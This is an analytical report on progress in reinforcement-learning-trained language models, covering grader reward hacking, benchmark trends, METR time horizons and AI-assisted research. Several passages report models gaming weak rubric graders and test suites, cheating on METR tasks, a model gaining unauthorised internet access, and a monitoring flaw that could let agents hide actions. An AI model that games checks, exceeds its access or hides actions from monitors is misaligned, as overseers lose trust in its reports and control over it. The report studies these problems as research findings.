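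Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well this works. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong model as the grader. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the grader had newly accepted as met, and counted how many of these a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected:

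| Grader | Subject | Share rejected early in training | Share rejected late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 39% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 63% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 15–21% throughout | 15–21% throughout |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 19–28% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

With the weak grader, a growing share of the apparent progress was false. It often gave credit to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or merely touched on the right topic. The strong grader kept that share from growing, but it cost substantially more to run.

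A better grader didn't correct for flaws in the rubrics. After medical training with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' points rewarded an answer for containing something, and it's hard to list every way an answer could be wrong or tedious.

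This resembles the over-optimization of reward models in RLHF, including the drift towards longer answers. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader just as much on medical questions, so the problem isn't limited to the smallest model. However, other models did all the judging. Mahmoud and colleagues work for Scale AI, which sells training data. They also mention earlier warnings from 2025. Yun He and colleagues had seen models add wordy evaluations of their own answers to fool rubric graders, and Shashwat Goel and colleagues' work on research assistants suggested that a stronger judge may not confirm gains measured by a model's own grading.

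Graders can judge work better when they observe results instead of reading descriptions. For web design, the Qwen team had an agent click through each finished page in a browser, which made it harder for a model to earn points just by writing more code. The team also trained on real users' feedback and reported a gain of 13.3 points on one private benchmark. But user feedback arrives only as fast as people use the product. Microsoft AI still trained MAI-Thinking-1 on human preferences for helpfulness and safety, as well as on checkable tasks.

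Office work falls in between. Barber and Denain expect rapid growth in tasks that a program can check, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. But it may take months to learn whether a manager was right to drop a product or promote someone, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Research has the same problem. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) concludes that checking the work is often a bigger obstacle than the models' ability. Even if a grader confirms that an experiment ran as reported, that doesn't show whether the experiment was worth running.

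### Can stronger models write and check better tasks?

The pessimistic view is that each improvement in a model both uses up tasks and weakens graders. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) gives the clearest evidence. It took 49 problems from SWE-bench Verified and asked models for patches that would pass the tests but behave differently from the official fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the problems, and the newer Sonnet 5.5, given the same prompt, succeeded on 57.8%. A difference in behaviour isn't always an error, but on about 22% of the problems Sonnet 5.5's patch differed on an input mentioned in the bug report. The same tests were therefore a much less reliable reward for the newer model. The Qwen team likewise concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves.

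Optimists reply that a developer can use the stronger model to find and fix those gaps before training begins, and there is some evidence for this. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, AI agents investigated suspicious problems and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken problems, fewer than the 249 that human engineers identified. The Qwen team's automatic filter for faulty tasks improved RL results on two of three software benchmarks. Well-built graders can also withstand attempts to cheat. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), agents tried to game the grader on 15 of 20 very long programming tasks, and none of the attempts earned a reward.

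For the loop to sustain itself, a model trained on machine-written tasks would have to write better tasks for its successor, and the successor would have to do the same. Each of the results above covers only one step. In his 2025 post on Redwood Research's blog, Greenblatt expected models to help more and more with building environments, without any sudden takeoff. He guessed that engineers take a few days to design a good new class of environment, and that models would be able to do this mostly on their own in about three years.

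The optimists' case is strongest in programming and mathematics, where running the code or checking a proof can expose a mistake that every model has missed. With an essay or a research plan, the model that writes the rubric and the model that applies it may miss the same mistakes, and a developer would need people to find them.

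## Has measured progress slowed since reasoning models appeared?

Measured progress had not slowed as of mid-November 2026. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen at least as fast in 2026 as it did in 2025. METR's time horizons also kept growing until spring 2026, when METR's tasks became too easy to measure the best models. RL compute has probably grown much more slowly than it did between o1 and o3, so other sources of progress seem to have compensated. AI-assisted research is probably one of them, at least at Anthropic, but nobody outside the companies can say how much each source contributed.

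### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The first four scores below come from a table Epoch AI published in 2026. Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra separately after the model was released in September.

| Model | Release | ECI | Points per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 22 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 11 |
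| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

Measured progress was fastest during the period when reasoning models arrived. The rate then halved, but it picked up again after GPT-5. Epoch AI fits a straight line rising 14 points a year to the record scores since September 2024.

In another analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in the best score sped up by about 90% in April 2024, to about 15 points a year. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. OpenAI did not announce o1 until September 2024, so reasoning training can't fully explain a change that began in April. Non-reasoning models were also improving faster by then. Between GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the best non-reasoning score rose 10 points, or 11 a year. Epoch AI's average for non-reasoning models is 6 points a year because it includes the flat year after GPT-4. The April date is uncertain,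 though. If scores jumped when o1 arrived, fitting two straight lines to them could date the speed-up several months too early.

A short pause in the record score can easily look like a stall. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, and no model beat that until Astra. The record rose by less than a point in four months, then by more than four points at once. From April to September, it rose at a rate of 14 or 15 points a year, which matches the trend. The 90% interval around each of the two earlier scores spans about six points, or nearly half a year of progress, so small differences between successive models mean little.

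The latest score is well above the trend. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, lists its score as 174. That would be 24 points above GPT-5, a rate of 19 points a year. But Epoch AI recalculates the index whenever it adds models and tests, which can move scores by several points. In Globaia's newer copy of the data, GPT-4 scores 122, about four points lower than in the table. A single model also isn't enough to show that progress at the frontier has sped up.

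### Time horizons up to spring 2026

METR has reported these time horizons at a 50% success rate:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (when tested) | at least 16 hours |

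The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

In January, METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates, including one from the UK's AI Security Institute, put the recent doubling time at about four months. That is longer than METR's 89 days but still much shorter than the seven months METR originally reported.

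The data after that can't show whether the trend continued. METR estimates each horizon by fitting a logistic curve to the model's results. In a simple form, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is well determined only if the tests include enough tasks that the model often fails. The January update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and 31 is still very few.

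Suppose β is 0.6 and all 31 tasks take exactly eight hours. A model with a 16-hour horizon should solve 60% of them, or about 19. A model with a 32-hour horizon should solve 70%, or about 22. A doubling that took four months would therefore add about three solved tasks, a difference that luck alone could easily produce. This is the basic reason METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

### Cheating and the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

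By June 2026, METR's estimates also depended on how it counted cheating. In its post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it gave a horizon of 11 hours if attempts in which the model exploited the test instead of doing the task counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. A third way of treating them gave 71 hours. METR did not consider any of the figures robust.

The range is so wide because the fitted curve is nearly flat for such long tasks. With a slope (β) of 0.6, horizons of 11, 71 and 270 hours correspond to success rates of 44%, 71% and 84% on a 16-hour task, so reclassifying a modest share of attempts can multiply the horizon several times.

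None of the three figures is obviously correct. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure probably understates its ability. Counting them as successes rewards the wrong behaviour. Reasoning training can teach models to exploit weak graders, so the problem may grow as the training scales up. The data don't establish that horizons have stopped growing since Opus 4.6, as the lowest figure suggests, or that growth has accelerated sharply, as the highest suggests.

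### Benchmarks launched since 2025

Scores on newer tests show the same trend as the ECI. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve without training. The best model scored 0.5% at launch, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

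The two scores differ because of the *harness*, the software that presents the task to the model and manages what it remembers. ARC Prize got 62.7% with the standard harness it uses to compare models from different companies. The higher score came with one that used OpenAI's own tools for managing long contexts. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called Astra "a meaningful step change" in a comment on OpenAI's launch page. Even the lower score supports him, but the 37-point gap shows that the harness can matter as much as a new generation of models.

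When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6%. The two scores are not exactly comparable because Epoch AI corrected the problem set in between and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, but the corrections can't plausibly explain such a large difference.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a programming test. Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released ten weeks earlier, scored 56.3%, and Astra scored 65.5%.

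Individual benchmarks exaggerate the speed of progress because scores typically rise fastest in the middle of the range and developers focus on prominent tests. These results are good evidence that models are still improving quickly, but they can't show whether the pace is higher or lower than in 2025. The ECI is better suited to that question because it combines many tests of different difficulty.

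### Where progress looks weaker

Models are much less reliable than their 50% horizons suggest. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's older set of tasks, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that its horizon at an 80% success rate was only 27 minutes, about the same as for earlier models. The ratio between those horizons implies a slope (β) of about 0.58 in METR's curve, and extending the curve to a 90% success rate gives a horizon of about seven minutes.

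Horizons at higher reliability are much shorter, but they matter more to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it. The 80% horizon is still growing, and at a similar rate. Opus 4.6 reached 1 hour 10 minutes three months later, and the AI Security Institute's estimate of a four-month doubling time was for this measure.

Stronger contrary evidence comes from tasks taken from OpenAI's own research. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the company's models made no clear progress on these tasks during 2026. The tasks are closer to real work than a mathematics contest is, but they are one company's internal test, and scores can stay flat for a while because the remaining tasks are much harder than the ones already solved.

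Models may also be weak at learning from experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench in July, which uses a complex board game to test whether models improve through repeated play. The models struggled. This is evidence of a gap in what models can do, but EBR-bench is too new to show whether the gap is closing.

### How the forecasts of a slowdown turned out

In 2025, Ord and Josh You of Epoch AI warned that progress could slow once RL compute could no longer grow cheaply. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, noted that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace once RL made up a large share of compute spending.

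| Forecast | Due | Record by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| You: RL compute slows to the growth rate of total training compute | perhaps by 2026 | Probably right, though companies publish no totals |
| You: progress in reasoning models may then slow | soon afterwards | No slowdown in the ECI |
| Ord: another jump or two from cheap RL after GPT-5 | no date | Scores kept rising, but RL's contribution is unknown |
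| Ord: a little slowing in 2026, appreciable slowing from 2027 | 2026 and 2027 | No slowing in 2026 so far; the main forecast is not yet due |
| *METR Time Horizons*: slower growth in horizons | 2026 or 2027 | Impossible to tell since spring 2026 |

Josh You wrote only that progress "may" slow, so the record doesn't refute him. It does count against the simple version of the argument, in which compute drives nearly all the gains. If that were true, yearly gains should have fallen by about four-fifths, but they rose slightly after GPT-5.

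Ord's forecast about RL is harder to grade because he was predicting the contribution of one input, while the ECI measures the combined effect of all of them. The ECI gain from GPT-5 to Astra was 17 points, nearly four times the gain from o1 to o3. That is more than most readers would have expected from "another jump or two", but Ord could reply that much of it came from longer thinking or better methods. His clearest prediction, an appreciable slowdown in 2027, has not yet been tested.

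### Compute, pretraining and longer thinking

By a rough calculation, growth in RL compute could explain at most about half of the recent progress. The tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 came with a gain of 4.4 points on the ECI. If every tenfold increase brings the same gain, a hundredfold increase between GPT-5 and Astra, the most that Ord thought affordable, would account for about 9 of the 17 points. Growth of fourfold a year would account for fewer than 3.

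The true return could be lower than 4.4 points, since o3 probably had other advantages over o1. It could be higher now, because developers have had two years to improve their tasks and methods. Still, RL compute would have to be much more productive than in 2025 to explain the whole gain by itself.

The underlying models seem to have improved too. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra without a chain of thought and put its 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is imprecise, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour, because Astra solved most of the tasks. The same researchers had earlier predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Even at 8 minutes, Astra would have passed the 7-minute mark more than a year ahead of that forecast.

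The test doesn't allow thinking, so longer thinking can't explain that result, but a larger or better pretrained model might. OpenAI's prices fit this explanation, since Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But prices also reflect what customers will pay, and RL may improve answers given without written reasoning.

The evidence is mixed on whether progress depends on using more inference compute. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' main index with a score of 65, but wrote 275 million tokens, almost four times the median. It took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. Ord would expect this if developers were achieving progress through longer answers. Yet Astra matched Fable 5.1 on an earlier version of the index at about 40% of the cost, and used fewer tokens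 than any other system on Artificial Analysis' programming index. Developers seem able to reach top scores with or without ever longer answers.

### AI-assisted research

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much AI contributes to its own development. It divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and had Claude rate how much of the work it did in each. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level request and a person then approves the result. According to Globaia, the share of work that Claude led rose from 1% in March 2026 to 12% in May and 26% in August. Claude did none of the work entirely on its own.

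Anthropic compared Claude's ratings of itself with ratings by its staff. Claude and the staff gave the same rating 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two staff members gave the same rating only 35% of the time. Claude's ratings are therefore reasonably consistent, but they measure who does the work rather than how fast it gets done, and a company can automate a quarter of its work without moving much faster.

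METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks from August to October examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It used Anthropic's version of the ECI and included unreleased models. Scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one as 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

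METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, though steady growth in compute could still account for much of the original 15 points a year. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, while stressing that this was uncertain and that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI assistance accounts for 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, AI assistance multiplies the pace by about 1.7 (2^0.8) and everything else multiplies it by about 1.15 (2^0.2).

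The doubling is less certain than the headline figure suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that its index relies on easily checked tasks and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

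Epoch AI's public scores suggest that part of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up with its rivals:

| Period | Best Anthropic model, points per year | Best model from any company, points per year |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to September 2025 | 13 | 15 |
| September 2025 to June 2026 | 22 | 18 |

Anthropic's public models improved 1.7 times as fast in the second period, but the frontier improved only 1.2 times as fast. In September 2025, Anthropic's best model was 3 points behind GPT-5, and by June 2026 Anthropic held the record. Catching up is easier than leading, because a follower knows what is possible and can learn from what its rivals publish. However, according to METR, the comparison with other companies might understate the acceleration if those companies' earlier models were more closely tuned to the benchmarks, since their scores would have started too high.

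The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with the Mythos models, with no change in the underlying pace. The unreleased models that followed make that explanation harder to believe, but outsiders can't test them.

Staff reports are much weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates little weight. In an earlier review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) criticized a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find such estimates hard to make.

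Even if individual productivity were measured accurately, progress would not necessarily speed up by the same factor. Thomas Kwa of METR discusses this problem in a post about how much more code Anthropic now produces. Suppose that writing code once took half of a researcher's time and that AI makes it 12 times as fast. If the other half takes as long as before, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.5/12 ≈ 0.54 of the original time, so the researcher works 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would work only twice as fast. Experiments also have to wait for chips, and faster coding does not make more of them available.

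Anthropic had not declared a sustained doubling in the pace of progress by mid-November. Its safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, where AI is a plausible cause. In documents for its stock-market listing, it said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). The technical report on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, published days later, still did not declare the threshold met, a decision that thezvi disputes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The interval around the ratio of 1.9 is wide enough to support either position.

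### Why outsiders cannot divide the credit

The companies have data that would settle much of this, but they have chosen to keep it private. Before the report was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that revealing what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could hand others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are credible, but readers have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. They also can't simply rely on Anthropic's own account, because METR judged that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

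For other companies, there is no comparable assessment. None of the leading developers has published how much compute its 2026 models used for pretraining and for RL. Without those totals, the same 17-point gain from GPT-5 to Astra fits many explanations:

| Assumed growth in RL compute | Assumed gain per tenfold increase | Points from RL compute | Points from everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 4.4 | 2.6 | 14.4 |
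| 100 times | 4.4 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| 100 times | 8 | 16 | 1 |

In the first row, RL compute contributes little to progress, so a limit on its growth would have little effect. In the last row, RL compute accounts for nearly all the progress, which would slow sharply if developers could not afford the next hundredfold increase.

Compute totals would rule out some of these rows, but a developer would also need to publish how scores rose during RL, with the base model and answer length held fixed. Even then, some of the gain could not be credited to pretraining or RL alone, because it depended on improving both. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, longer pretraining made each tenfold increase in RL compute yield a larger gain.

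## How could one tell a lasting slowdown from a temporary lull?

Someone watching only public scores would need most of a year to detect a return to the slower pace of 2023, and still wouldn't know its cause. Since reasoning models appeared, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has five times gone more than three months with hardly any gain, and progress resumed each time. To tell a lasting slowdown from a lull, one has to know how much compute went into the models and how the results of training changed with it. Companies keep most of that information private, but outsiders can measure some useful signs.

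### Five causes of a flat stretch

Test scores could flatten for at least five reasons. The return on compute may have fallen. Compute may be growing more slowly while the return on it holds steady. The tests may have become too easy to register further gains. Developers may be holding back their best models. Or progress may depend on a new method that nobody has scaled up yet. The outlook depends heavily on the cause, because researchers can replace an easy test within months, whereas a falling return would last until someone found a better method.

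The table lists what one would expect to see in a lasting slowdown and in a temporary lull. These expectations follow from how the training works, and nobody has tested them on a real slowdown. A held-out training curve shows how a model's score on problems the developer kept out of training changes during RL.

| Cause | Held-out training curves | Compute spending | New, harder tests | Tokens needed for the same score | Pass@k at large k |
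|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The return on compute falls | Each tenfold increase adds fewer points, even with new base models | Keeps growing | Scores rise slowly | Fall slowly despite more RL | Flat, with pass@1 close behind |
| Compute grows more slowly | Same gain per tenfold increase, but tenfold increases take longer | Growth drops | Scores rise slowly | Fall slowly, in step with compute | Same change per tenfold increase as before |
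| Tests reach their upper limit | Still rising on problems with room for improvement | Keeps growing | Scores rise quickly | Keep falling | Near 100% on old tests, lower on new ones |
| Developers delay or withhold releases | Still rising inside the company, except during pauses in training | Keeps growing | No results for the best models, then a jump | No new figures, then a sudden drop | No new figures |
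| A new method is not yet scaled | Flat for the old method, steep for the new one in small runs | Shifts towards experiments | Gains in a few areas only | May rise at first | Rises on problems the old method never solved |

Falling returns to compute and slower growth in compute can produce identical scores. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a series of models' scores, and compute grows fourfold a year, scores rise by about 6 points a year (10 × log₁₀ 4 ≈ 6). If the yearly gain then drops to 3 points, the return may have halved to 5 points per tenfold increase, or compute growth may have slowed to twofold a year (10 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 3). One can tell which happened only from the developers' compute figures, which are unpublished.

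Held-out curves would be the best evidence if companies published them for a single base model with a fixed answer length. The curves would have to cover at least two tenfold increases in compute, because the middle of an S-shaped curve looks straight. They would also have to cover several subjects, because Cheng and colleagues found that the accuracy of predictions from such curves depends on the mix of training problems and the test's subject.

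Token counts are the most practical sign for outsiders, because anyone with access to a model can measure them. By Ord's rule, fourfold growth in RL compute has about the same effect as doubling inference compute, so a year of fourfold growth should halve the tokens needed for a given score. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. On OpenAI's own test of professional work, the new model scored 6.2 points higher with 22% fewer output tokens, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). At that rate, token use would fall by 70% in a year, more than the rule predicts. But this is one in-house test, and a developer can also reduce token use by training a model to be concise.

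Pass@k could show whether RL still widens the range of problems a model can solve, but it is expensive to measure. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $4.00 per task on Artificial Analysis' main index, so 1,024 attempts at each of 100 such tasks would cost about $410,000. The comparison also requires the base model, which the leading companies do not release. The result can also depend on the training mixture. Cheng and colleagues found that Qwen's pass@1,024 on a set of programming problems moved in opposite directions depending on whether they trained it on mathematics alone or added programming problems.

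A new method is the hardest cause to recognise in advance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI's statistics, projected the best models' scores for the year after the start of September 2024 from the trend up to then, and found that the projection was slightly too low. The paper attributes this to reasoning models, which set all the later records. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and nothing in the earlier scores pointed to it.

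### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, developers interrupted training and withheld a model for reasons unrelated to returns on compute. In August, OpenAI stopped RL for two weeks on models it meant to release and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. At the end of the month, Anthropic announced that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

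In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. It resumed RL on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI also cancelled its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety problems. It released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after that decision, as reported in Playtech.ro's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026).

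These interruptions were short compared with those the ECI can detect. At 15 points a year, the best score rises by about 1 point in 25 days, the combined length of OpenAI's two pauses. Cancelling an October release in favour of one on 17 November caused a delay of at most 47 days, equivalent to about 2 points at that rate.

Extra security also uses compute. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs about 20% as much compute as the models it monitors, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. With a fixed supply of chips, that leaves the models with a sixth less compute (1/1.2 ≈ 0.83). For a developer whose compute grows fourfold a year, this is a one-time setback of 1.6 months. It would subtract another 2 points if all progress came from compute, but some comes from other sources, so the loss would be smaller.

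The delays overlap, so adding them up exaggerates their effect. Still, the total of about 5 points is larger than the shortfall that a return to the 2023 pace would cause in its first six months. An analyst who didn't know about the pauses could mistake them for the start of a lasting slowdown.

OpenAI's scores kept rising. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on Artificial Analysis' main index, about 5 points more than GPT-6 Astra, at a 36% lower cost per task. Rivals also kept releasing models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 still led the index, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60. A pause at one company has little effect on the best score in the field while its competitors continue.

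A pause in releases by all the leading developers would flatten public scores even if training worked as well as ever. Outsiders would then depend on assessments of unreleased models, which can change estimates of progress considerably. According to Globaia, METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress was higher than the one in Anthropic's own system card, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

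More interruptions are possible. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

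### How soon the index would reveal a slowdown

Epoch AI puts the pace of the best ECI score at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. If progress fell back to the earlier pace, the two paths would separate as follows:

| Time since the slowdown | Gain at 15 points a year | Gain at 8 points a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 7.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
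| 12 months | 15.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |

Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5's score a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, or about 3.2 points either way. The difference between two scores with independent errors of that size is uncertain by about 4.5 points (3.2 × √2). The gap between the paths reaches that size only after about eight months.

Treating the errors as independent is pessimistic, because models released close together take many of the same tests, so some of their errors should cancel when their scores are compared. But the intervals have widened, from 2.8 points for o1 to 6.4 for Fable 5. The method fixes GPT-5 at 150, so uncertainty about the scale probably grows as scores move away from that point.

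Fitting a line to several record scores gives a better estimate of the pace of progress than comparing two. From September 2024 to June 2026, records scattered around Epoch AI's trend line with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, and a new record arrived every 53 days on average. If both figures stayed the same, four new records over five months would give the new pace to within about 6 points a year either way (again a 90% interval), and eight over a year would give it to within about 2. For a measured pace of 8 points a year, the interval would run from 2 to 14 after five months and from 6 to 10 after a year. These are best cases, because a real slowdown would probably produce fewer records and some errors affect all new models alike.

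Ho and colleagues tested a faster detection method on simulated models whose rate of improvement doubled at a known date. They fitted a line with one bend to the best scores and counted an acceleration as detected when the slope after the bend was steep enough compared with the slope before it. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two to three months. Detection took about four times as long with four times the moderate noise as it did with half the moderate noise.

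This speed came with a high rate of false alarms. When the simulated pace never changed, the method still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. At the 38% rate, if the true chance of a change were 20%, a method that never missed a real change would give 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones in 100 occasions, so only 40% of its alarms would be right. Ho and colleagues recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

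The tests covered only speed-ups, and a complete stop would be harder to detect with this kind of method. The method fits a line to record scores, and if progress stopped, no model would set a new record. The line would keep its slope, so an analyst would have to look at the number of days since the last record or at models that fell short of it.

The one real change of pace so far took much longer to establish than the simulated ones. Even with data up to December 2025, some 20 months after its best estimate of the break, Epoch AI's analysis gave a 90% interval for the date that ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and an interval for the size of the speed-up that ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times. Ho and colleagues' method gave a speed-up of 1.95 times, just short of their threshold of a doubling. A safer approach is to compare how well different curves predict scores left out of the fit, as Epoch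 AI did in its later study of acceleration.

### How long past lulls lasted

Epoch AI's table of record scores, with GPT-6 Astra added, contains five stretches since September 2024 in which the record rose by less than a point for more than three months:

| From | To | Days | Gain during the stretch | Jump at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (September 2024) | o1 | 96 | none | 6.0 |
| o1 (December 2024) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 | none | 2.0 |
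| o3 (April 2025) | GPT-5 | 113 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | GPT-6 Astra | 133 | 0.8 | about 4.5 |

Together these stretches take up 549 of the 721 days between o1-mini and Astra, so the record was nearly flat for about three-quarters of the fastest two years on the index. The earlier lull after GPT-4 was far longer than any one of them. No model beat GPT-4's score for 352 days, and the one that finally did led by only 0.3 points, much less than the error.

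A lull of three or four months is ordinary, but six months without a new record would be unusual. If records arrived at random, at an average of one every 53 days, about 3% of gaps would last longer than six months. With about seven gaps a year, the chance of at least one that long in any given year would be one in five. Real gaps have been more regular than random arrival would produce, and the longest since 2024 is 104 days.

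A lull is also weaker evidence of a lasting slowdown when it follows an unusually high score, such as the 174 that Globaia lists for Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's trend line stood at about 168 when that model came out, and at its current slope it won't reach 174 until mid-April 2027. If the score holds up, five months without a new record would only put the frontier back on the trend line.

### What gets published and what gets tested

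Public training curves come mostly from runs that succeeded. Khatri and colleagues first tried each change to their method for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, because some choices made training unstable beyond that scale. They trained a version for longer only if it had proved stable. This is a sensible way to find a good method, but the resulting long, smooth curves are little evidence of how often an untried method fails. Companies could also stop publishing curves during a lull, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the runs had flattened or the results were too valuable to share.

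The choice of tests introduces a different bias. According to Ho and colleagues, Epoch AI's collection favours widely used tests of economically valuable tasks that models have not yet mastered. In summer 2026, Epoch AI added nine tests in one month and then another 13, seven of which feed into the ECI. The forum post *General capability* argues that benchmarks are "substantially endogenous to the models", meaning people design them around what current models can and can't do.

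This matters because a test that is hard for today's models will seem to show acceleration even when progress is steady. The ECI assumes that a model's score on a test follows

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test and α sets how sharply scores respond to capability. If capability rises in equal steps, scores on one test might go 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Someone who watched only the first five scores would report a breakthrough, and someone who watched only the last five would report a slowdown.

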